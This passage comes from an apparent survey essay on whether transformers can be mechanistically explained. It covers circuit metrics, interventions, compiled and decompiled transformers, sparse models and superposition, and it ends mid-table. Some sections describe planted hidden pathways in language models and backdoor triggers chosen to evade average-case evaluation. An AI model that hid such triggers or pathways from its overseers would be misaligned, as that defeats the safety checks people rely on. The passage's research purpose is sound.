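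The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If you average first and then divide, the circuit recovers 89%. If you divide first, you get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the real circuit. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The 87% is therefore a poor guide to how well the circuit does on any one sentence.

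The replacement method can also change the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Miller and colleagues looked at a tiny transformer that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections is needed only for information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit has to include this connection if excluded connections are set to zero, but can leave it out if they take their values from another input, because those values preserve the information. A theorem that no circuit with at most $k$ connections is faithful could therefore be true for one kind of replacement and false for the other.

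Averages also hide the worst cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) lists the inputs on which published circuits do worst. One circuit is meant to predict the next argument name in a Python function's description. On one of its worst inputs, the full model correctly predicts "node", but the circuit predicts "file", a name from the prompt that supplied the replacement values. Another circuit completes phrases like "lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. On one of its worst inputs, its top answer is "95", the same as the model's, so comparing only top answers would show no error.

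### Inputs that never occur

Rao distinguishes worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input, from expected error, the average disagreement over a probability distribution. He claims that every explanation shorter than $K(f)$ has nonzero error under both measures. This is true for worst-case error but false for expected error, because inputs with probability zero don't affect the average.

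Suppose only the first 24 of the 1,024 inputs ever occur. A function outputs "no" for all 24, and its outputs for the other 1,000 come from a random table. The function's Kolmogorov complexity is about 1,000 bits, but the explanation "the output is always no" has an expected error of zero.

In his proof, Rao does consider inputs that never occur. He argues that if a short explanation were right on all other inputs, you could describe the function in fewer than $K(f)$ bits by adding corrections to the explanation. But in the example the corrections take 1,000 bits, so there is no contradiction. His later theorem that a perfect explanation takes exactly $K(f)$ bits fails for the same reason if "perfect" means zero expected error. The minimum is then the length of the shortest program that agrees with $f$ on every input that can occur.

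Perhaps every string has some chance of occurring in practice, but someone typing at random on a keyboard with 95 characters would produce a particular 100-character password with a probability of about $10^{-198}$. An explanation can therefore ignore that password under any non-negligible error tolerance.

### From one prompt to every string

For yes-or-no answers, the shortest account of the outputs is never much longer than the number of inputs in D, because it can list the answers in order. So if $k$ is 8,000 bits, about a paragraph, a theorem that considers only outputs needs a D with more than 8,000 inputs. If $k$ is the 320 billion bits that someone could read in eighty years, D needs more than 320 billion inputs, or 640 billion if 11% of the answers may be wrong. GPT-2 accepts about $10^{47}$ different ten-token prompts, which is more than enough, but people will never type more than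 a minute fraction of them.

Most research on circuits uses a D between these extremes, such as all sentences that fit a template. The choice of template also affects the explanation. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each addend, from one to eight. For each group, he measured how much every connection in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, matters to the answer, then compared the rankings of connections across groups. When he set the threshold for similarity at a correlation of 0.6, the groups formed about five families, such as problems whose first number is longer and problems whose second number is longer. Swapping the two numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

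An explanation of how this model adds might therefore need about five parts, while an explanation of how it adds two three-digit numbers needs only one. But that number depends on the correlation threshold. With a threshold of 0.4 there is only one family, and as the threshold approaches 1 every group becomes its own family. Different rankings also don't prove that the model uses different algorithms.

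Requiring an explanation to hold for every possible input makes it larger still. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies explanations that are sets of input features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features determines the model's answer, whatever values the other features take. If this must be true for all inputs, a feature can be left out only if it never matters, so the explanation often includes nearly every feature. This is one reason researchers have moved to explanations that need to hold only with, say, 95% probability.

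With such probabilities, it can be easier to find an explanation of a model's overall behaviour than of a single decision. Suppose a bank refuses only applicants who have debts and no job, and that half the applicants have debts and, independently, half have no job. Ann has debts and a job, so the bank accepts her. The bank accepts 75% of all applicants, but only 50% of those with debts. Adding "she has debts" to the explanation of Ann's acceptance therefore makes it worse, although "she has debts and a job" is perfect. So a search that adds or removes one feature at a time can go wrong.

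Bassan and colleagues prove that it can't happen when the score is an average over all inputs. If the distribution is also a fixed dataset, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a set from which nothing can be removed, even for a neural network. The same task is NP-hard for a single decision.

Whether a short explanation exists is a separate question, and one is more likely to exist for a single decision than for the whole model, since an explanation that works everywhere also works near any one input. Rao goes further and claims that, for smooth functions, the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the region's radius. His proof divides a large region into small balls and gives each ball its own constant, but it doesn't count these constants in the explanation's length. With $d$ input features, the number of balls grows as the $d$-th power of the radius, so the claim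 is justified only for regions small enough to need only one constant. His lower bound for explanations of smooth functions over the whole input space is also flawed, because he states it for every such function, including constant functions, which can be explained in one line.

### Simplifications that fail on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation that works on familiar inputs may fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. Its first layer seems to compute each position's nesting depth, which its second layer uses to attend to the right bracket.

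One study simplified a transformer's second layer by keeping only the few directions in which its queries and keys vary most. With four directions, the simplified network's predictions almost always matched the original's on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The main directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the bracket depth is odd or even, and to miss finer ones that the network needs for unfamiliar patterns.

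*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simpler demonstration of the same problem. A small network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two main directions of its activations, it still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It beat chance on the hard feature only when they kept at least four directions.

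A simplification can also be more accurate than the network it is supposed to explain. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its single best match, the result agreed with the original except when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs the original was right only about 75% of the time and the simplified network did slightly better, so someone who relied on the simplified version would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

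Similar gaps appear in larger transformers trained on Java programs. With a single attention head simplified, one of these networks agreed with the original on only 75% of repeated words in Java, and on as few as 61% in other programming languages. The head seems to copy words from earlier in the text. But there was no visible gap on Java code nested more deeply than in training, so unfamiliar inputs don't always produce one.

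These results suggest, but don't prove, that $k$ has to grow as D gets wider, because more directions are needed to match the network on new patterns. Friedman and colleagues chose the directions using 1,000 training sequences, and they acknowledge that also using unfamiliar sequences might shrink the gap. There could be an equally small simplification that works on both kinds of sequence.

### When ordinary inputs make the search harder

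Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) prove in *Hard to Explain* that the obvious response, limiting D to realistic inputs, can make explanations much harder to find. Their example is a decision tree that classifies images as "0" or "1". An explanation of why it classified an image as "0" is a set of pixels that guarantees this answer whatever the other pixels are. An algorithm can find such a set, with no unnecessary pixels, in polynomial time if the other pixels may form any pattern, realistic or not, but the problem becomes NP-hard if only realistic images count.

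This is because detecting which images are realistic may take a neural network. Such a detector can encode a puzzle and accept an image only if its pixels solve it. Checking whether any realistic image would get a different answer then means solving the puzzle, however simple the tree is. Amir and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of explanation types, the difficulty of explaining the detector carries over to explaining the model. For linear classifiers, finding the smallest sufficient set goes from polynomial time to $\Sigma_2^p$, the same class as finding a circuit that works on all inputs.

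Restricting D to realistic images never makes the smallest explanation larger, because a set of pixels that guarantees the answer for all images also guarantees it for realistic ones. The restriction therefore favors the claim that a small explanation exists, though it may make one harder to find. If the model is a neural network, the restriction doesn't move the problem to a harder complexity class, because explaining neural networks is already that hard in the worst case without it.

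An explanation that holds only for ordinary English text depends on a definition of ordinary English text, which might be as long as a language model. A human reader already has a good idea of what ordinary text looks like, so it seems reasonable not to count the definition toward the explanation's length. A theorem based on Kolmogorov complexity would have to make that exclusion explicit.

### Activations that no input produces

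D contains interventions as well as inputs, and interventions can put a network into states that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is nearly unavoidable when researchers swap the values of individual neurons between inputs. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first value from the first input and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Enough swaps will produce a state outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons. The paper also measures unnatural activations under three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

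Often this does no harm, because later layers ignore the difference. But an intervention can also switch on what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In their example, a network answers "A" if at least one of three neurons fires. The first two neurons fire on natural inputs of type A, and the third never fires on natural inputs. A researcher tries to turn a B into an A by adding the average difference between the two types. For one of the two B inputs, the network then answers "A" as the researcher predicted, but only because the third neuron fires.

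In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how serious this is by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After each successful intervention, they could switch the pathways off and check whether the intervention still worked.

Distributed alignment search was very good at finding the planted pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", pathways that push individual neurons outside their normal range supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of the search's successes. The distance between altered and natural activations didn't help to identify these cases. On that task, the two simplest distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing, so the interventions that worked for the wrong reason tended to be closer to natural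 activations than the others.

The more important question is whether this happens in models that nobody has tampered with. Liu and Chen checked whether successes held up when they forced every later neuron to stay within its normal range. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only when the search was forced to avoid the directions that normally carry the answer. These results are reassuring about the ordinary use of these methods, but the true figures could be higher, because the check was unreliable for planted pathways that kept each neuron within its normal range and made only the combination unusual.

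Some researchers now report how far their interventions move activations from their natural values. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes three kinds of intervention on Gemma 3 that changed the length of the activation vectors by no more than the natural variation between prompts. The activations moved about as far at each token position, but the effect on the model's stated confidence differed greatly between positions. General disruption therefore can't explain the effect. A hidden pathway still could, because distance was a poor way to identify the planted pathways.

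If a sceptic put every possible activation into D, an explanation would have to predict what dormant pathways do in states that the network never enters. Excluding every unnatural state would be too strict, because swapping one variable and leaving the rest alone often creates such a state.

As a compromise, Grant and colleagues suggest training the alignment map to keep swapped activations close to natural ones that have the same variable values. In a small artificial task, this cut the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept the IIA above 99%. They warn that smaller distances reduce the risk of hidden pathways without removing it.

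### A dilemma for the sceptic

If D contains fifty prompts about state capitals, a small causal explanation may well exist, in which case a theorem that rules one out is false. If D instead contains every string and ε limits the worst-case error, one strange string is enough to refute a short explanation. The theorem may then be true, but it will also apply to the chatbot with the secret password, which most people would say they understood.

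The natural middle course is to take ordinary text as D and allow an average error of a few percent. The sceptic must then show that the incompressible part of a model's behaviour affects a large share of its outputs on ordinary text. A model might have memorised billions of obscure facts that almost never come up, and an explanation could omit them all and stay within the tolerance. Measurements of how much a model has stored are not enough to show this effect, because they don't measure how often the model uses what it stored.

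A sceptic can fairly object, as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, that rare inputs are often the risky ones. For example, someone who hid a trigger in a model would make sure that it hardly ever occurred by chance, so an average over ordinary text would not reveal it.

But an explanation can mention the trigger without reproducing everything that follows it. "After this password, the chatbot recites a stored table of digits" takes about 660 bits for the password, plus one sentence. A safety team could learn what it needs to know from this explanation, even though it gets most of the digits wrong. To reflect this, ε would have to weight each mistake by its importance, so that missing the password adds a lot to the error and missing a digit adds almost nothing. The sceptic would then have to prove that the important behaviour is itself incompressible, which neither Rao nor Suzuki and Wang attempt.

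## Compiled and fully reverse-engineered transformers

One transformer with a short causal explanation is enough to refute the claim that no transformer has one, and researchers can now build such transformers deliberately. They write a program, then compile it into weights, so they know the explanation before the network exists. A sceptic can fairly dismiss these networks as artificial, but it is harder to dismiss trained networks whose learned algorithms researchers have reverse-engineered from the weights.

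### Writing programs for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every variable in a RASP program holds one value for each token. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does. Moving information between positions, as attention does, takes a pair of operations:

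- *Select* compares every position with every other position and records which pairs meet some condition.
- *Aggregate* gives each position the average of a variable over the positions it selected.

To reverse the word "hey", each position selects the position equally far from the other end and copies the letter there, which gives "yeh". To count how often each letter of "hello" occurs, each position selects all the positions with the same letter and counts them, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

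A RASP program can't repeat a step as many times as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. This restriction rules out programs that a transformer couldn't run. A program also gives an upper limit on how many layers and attention heads a transformer needs to run it.

### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer without layer normalisation. It works in six steps:

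1. Draw a graph of the program's operations.
2. List the values that each variable can take.
3. Translate each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select–aggregate pair into an attention head.
4. Assign these to layers, so that each one comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

Their main example is a three-line program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The first line sets is_x to 1 wherever the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages is_x over the selected positions.

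The compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer. The first attention layer does nothing and exists only because the architecture has to start with one. The first MLP writes is_x, the second attention layer takes the average, and the last MLP does nothing. Attention can take an almost exact average because the compiler multiplies the attention scores by 100, so the selected tokens share nearly all the weight equally.

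Now suppose you intervene after the first MLP and set is_x to 1 at the "a". The program predicts what the rest of the network will compute:

| Input | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| is_x after the intervention | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer after the intervention | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

This compiled transformer refutes even the weakest version of the template, the "no transformer" version. The explanation is three lines long, and its error is close to zero on every input the network accepts. The alignment map is trivial because each variable has its own labelled dimension. Rotating the residual stream could disguise the network, but a linear map would undo the rotation.

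Compiled networks can do little to refute the claim that no *trained* transformer has a short explanation. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model, and Weiss and colleagues say that no one can write a strong language model in any programming language. Even a little training can also make a compiled network stop matching its program. When Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions, it still sorted almost perfectly, but it stored each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiler had given every possible position its own dimension.

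Some methods come closer to ordinary training. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that counts, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as that token. They then trained a transformer on the task, penalising it for attention patterns that differed from the program's. It reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns that looked like the program's. Other researchers train modified transformers with discrete attention and discrete variables so that a program can be read off the finished network (work cited in Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*). These networks learn from data, but their designers either chose the algorithm or made sure that the result would be readable.

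### Modular addition

The best-known transformer whose learned algorithm researchers have worked out adds numbers modulo 113, which means that sums wrap around after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs but got the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the others right, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

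The learned algorithm turns numbers into angles. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

1. The embedding converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$. If $\theta$ stands for $w_k a$ and $\varphi$ for $w_k b$, the cosine comes from the identity
$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi.$$
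3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, added up over several frequencies.

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the highest score goes to the $c$ that equals $a+b$ after wrapping around.

The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). One would be enough in principle, but the margin would be small, since the right answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers would score $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.998. Different frequencies give their highest wrong scores to different answers, so combining them widens the margin. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

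Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. The matrix that converts MLP activations into scores consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55%. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed those frequencies, and performance improved slightly when they removed all the others. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, presumably because the formula left out noise.

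The explanation is still an approximation. The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and the account of the MLP comes partly from fitting sines and cosines to its activations, which doesn't explain why the weights produce those activations. So an impossibility theorem could still hold for this network if it requires explanations to match every score exactly, but it is false if it allows a few percent of error, even when $D$ contains all 12,769 inputs and $M$ allows only linear maps. The explanation, including the five frequencies and their strengths, takes about a page for a reader who knows trigonometry.

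Other networks trained on the same task use different algorithms. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites a finding that some attention-free networks add without using the trigonometric identities. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can change which circuit a network learns, and one-layer MLPs use every available frequency while one-layer transformers use only a few. The paper also proposes a more abstract algorithm that the different networks would share. The variety makes "most transformers have short explanations" harder to support, because an explanation of one network may not work for the next. It doesn't help the sceptic much, though, since each of these algorithms is still short.

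### Multiplication and other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group: a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. The ways of rearranging five objects form another. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), researchers extended the explanation of modular addition to networks trained on other groups. The idea is to represent each element $g$ by a matrix $\rho(g)$, chosen so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. A network can then score each candidate answer $c$ by

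$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For suitable matrices, the trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, and that happens when $c$ is $a$ combined with $b$. In modular addition the matrices are rotations. The trace of a rotation is twice the cosine of its angle, so the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, the same as before apart from the factor of two.

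Modular multiplication seemed to be an exception. Networks learn it as well as addition, but when researchers first analysed them with the Fourier transform that had worked for addition, they found every frequency present. This suggested that the networks used a different, less interpretable algorithm for multiplication.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that the apparent mess came from using the wrong transform. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents of $3^2$ and $3^3$, which gives $3^5$, or 5. The exponent, called the discrete logarithm, turns multiplication into addition. When the researchers applied a Fourier transform to the exponents instead of the numbers, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clean groups.

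A theorem whose $M$ contained only the transform for addition might have been true of these networks, but it would have shown nothing about whether people can understand them. The exponents only relabel the inputs, and a mathematics student could learn this relabelling in an afternoon.

### Using an explanation to prove accuracy

An explanation of how a network works should make it easier to prove that the network performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 transformers with one attention head and no MLP. Each was trained from a different random starting point to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

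The transformers all work the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Even if the largest number is 60 and the other three are all 59, the 60 gets about 53% of the attention, so the model usually outputs 60.

You can prove how accurate such a network is without understanding it, by running it on all 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that use the explanation to avoid running every input. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

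| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row is about four million times shorter than brute force because it only considers sequences with at most three different numbers. The shortest proof replaces large parts of the calculation with the statement that attention increases with the size of the number. The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, but the short proofs can't guarantee as much.

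Most of this loss comes from what the explanation leaves out. The matrix that determines attention consists of one strong pattern, about 600 times as strong as the next, plus a remainder with no obvious structure. The remainder has little effect in practice, but a proof that doesn't examine it in detail has to assume the worst case. If 100 leftover terms each shift a score by 1 in a random direction, the total shift will typically be about 10, but such a proof has to allow for 100. In a deeper network, these worst-case errors compound from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors" and regard it as a key challenge for the approach. In one of their cruder proofs, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%.

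Brute force confirms that "attend to the largest number and copy it" predicts the output for 99.9% of all inputs, so these networks are also counterexamples to the claim that no trained transformer has a small explanation with little error. A sceptic can still claim that no small explanation has a short proof of its accuracy. That claim is open even for these tiny networks, though 102 attempts are not strong evidence that no short and tight proof exists. The claim matters for larger models because brute force soon becomes impossible. With twenty numbers instead of four, there would be about $10^{36}$ inputs.

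### Decompiling trained transformers

Each of these explanations took researchers a lot of work on one kind of network. Huang and colleagues automated the process and applied it to many tasks. Their method reverses compilation, turning an ordinary small transformer into a program in a dialect of RASP.

The method first rewrites the network as a program with a separate variable for every path through the layers. This rewrite is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, but it produces enormous programs. The method then deletes whatever has little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining matrices with simple rules, such as "select positions with the same token". Huang and colleagues count the program as a success if it matches the network's predictions at every position that matters on at least 90% of inputs.

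The first program extracted from a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines, and the final one had three. The final program averages all the tokens into a histogram and outputs the character with the highest bar. A program extracted from another network, trained to predict which brackets may come next in a sequence nested up to four deep, is almost as short. It allows an opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the sequence if none are.

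Counting lines makes the programs look shorter than they are, because one line can contain a whole matrix. With 100 possible tokens, a matrix that compares tokens with each other has 10,000 entries. Many of the extracted matrices are simple, but someone still had to look at the sorting program's matrix and notice that each number attends most to the next larger one.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in networks that still worked on the longer inputs, following a conjecture that transformers generalise in this way when a task has a short RASP program. (Research on that question often uses a stricter dialect called RASP-L, in which *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives programs for tasks such as counting, copying and addition.)

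| | Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

Huang and colleagues decompiled trained transformers into short programs for 17 of 28 tasks, at an error tolerance of 10%. This result is the closest thing to a sample that bears on the "most transformers" version of the template. The share among all trained networks would be lower, because the study kept only the network that generalised best on each task, and decompilation never worked on a task where the network failed to generalise.

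They suggest that the other networks rely on more tangled mechanisms that aren't like programs. That may be right, but some of the failures are clearly due to the method. It worked on networks for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but failed at a depth of 3 because it couldn't replace that network's layer normalisation with a linear step. People could probably still understand the depth-3 network, since the method worked for both shallower and deeper nesting.

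### Sparse models of code and stories

Arithmetic and bracket tasks are much simpler than language. Researchers have come closest to finding complete circuits in language models that were trained to be easy to interpret.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well with everything else frozen at its average value. At the same task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

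One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

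Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that averaging should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. The full model made this mistake on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, which correctly predicted untested behaviour outside the task it was built on.

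The paper acknowledges that its circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", the test that replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent. Freezing a node at its average is an easier test to pass than giving it values from random inputs, and in early experiments the circuits did much worse with random values. Some nodes also carry information in the exact size of their activation, which a label like "quote detector" leaves out.

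So the circuits refute a version of the template where $D$ is one narrow task and the test is average-value replacement. A theorem that required explanations to pass causal scrubbing could still be true of these models. Sparse training needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training for the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. They have had some early success in linking a sparse model to an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type.

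Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made the activations sparse instead of the weights. Their model, trained on short children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 MLP neurons each, but only eight neurons per layer may be active at each token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of that probability. Some of these neurons respond to the single words "for", "something" and "to", and others represent a named character and that character's hunger. Neurons in later layers raise the probability of "eat". Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

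They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. In 14 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the probability, and the median was 12. At most 40 of the model's 40,960 MLP neurons can be active at any one token, so these circuits are not as small as the total makes them seem. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, while the attention heads keep running as usual, so the explanation omits how information moves between tokens. Because each circuit explains only one prediction, these results count against a theorem whose $D$ is a single prompt, but leave open whether the whole model has a short explanation.

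### Tiny networks that nobody has explained

Even a small network can be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. *AlgZoo* reports that the largest one ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters and failed.

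The 432-parameter network is a recurrent network, not a transformer, though the collection also includes transformers. It has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers one at a time, and outputs the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds that. Others compare the latest number with the maximum of all the numbers except one. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle.

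ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. For practical purposes, the estimate must be at least as precise as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's stricter test for full understanding counts the bits of surprising facts the explanation relies on. For a network with 10 parameters, the explanation relied on 14 facts about the signs and sizes of weights, four comparisons, and two near-equalities worth 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. ARC thinks training put about that much information into the network, so nothing important remains unexplained.

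By this standard, the modular addition network might not count as explained either, because nobody derived its accuracy from its weights that efficiently. Gross and colleagues came closer to what ARC wants with their proofs, and they had a similar problem with leftover noise.

The 432-parameter network's small size weakens it as evidence for the sceptic. At 32 bits each, its weights take up 13,824 bits and would fit on a single page. If $k$ is 14,000 bits and $M$ allows the trivial map, the impossibility theorem is false for this network, even though nobody understands it. The network is hard to understand because of how its weights work together, and no limit on length can express that difficulty. To use such networks as evidence, the sceptic would have to replace $k$ with a limit on something like the work needed to derive the network's behaviour from the explanation. ARC also presents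 the network as a challenge for other researchers to solve, not as an unsolvable problem.

### Were the tasks chosen for having short algorithms?

A sceptic can reply that all these successes were easy cases. Researchers chose addition, sorting and matching brackets because people already knew short algorithms for them. Nobody knows a short algorithm for continuing an arbitrary piece of text, and if none exists, we learn little about Claude by explaining toy networks.

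This is the best reply available and is partly right. The successes aren't a random sample of tasks, so they can't establish that most trained transformers have short explanations. Huang and colleagues themselves doubt that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, and Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

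A short algorithm for the task doesn't guarantee a short explanation of the network, so these experiments could have failed, and some did. The modular addition network could have stored all 12,769 answers, and early in training it did memorise the ones it had seen. It later used trigonometry, though nobody had programmed it to and the people who chose the task didn't expect it. Finding the second largest of ten numbers also has a very short algorithm, yet the network that ARC trained to do it remains unexplained.

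The reply also changes the claim. If transformers are inexplicable only when their task has no short algorithm, the important premise is about the task, and it would apply equally to a decision tree or a person doing the same task. A sceptic who wants a theorem about transformers would have to find a task that has a short algorithm and prove that transformers trained on it nearly always learn something that can't be explained briefly. Modular addition is not such a task for at least one architecture and training procedure.

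Language may also be many tasks rather than one. Huang and colleagues extracted a program from a network that copies strings. The program finds the previous occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. Researchers have found attention heads that do this, called induction heads, in real language models. If a language model consisted of a million such programs, each taking a kilobyte to describe, a full explanation would be 8 billion bits long. Reading it non-stop would take two years, which is well within a lifetime.

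## Features in superposition

If a language model consists of a million small programs, those programs probably don't each have their own neurons. Networks seem to represent far more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than they have dimensions, so the features must overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it is the reason people most often give for thinking transformers are hard to explain. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) write in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that it "seems to pose a serious challenge" to interpreting current AI systems.

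The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap but some decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to store five features, each of which is usually 0. Give feature $i$ a direction $w_i$ of length 1, and let the layer's activation be

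$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{5} f_i\,w_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's value. No more than two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. The most even arrangement of five is a regular pentagon, in which neighbours are 72° apart and all other pairs are 144° apart.

The dot product of $h$ with a feature's direction gives the feature's value plus interference from every other active feature. Each of those features contributes its value times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs.

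| Active features (value 1) | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

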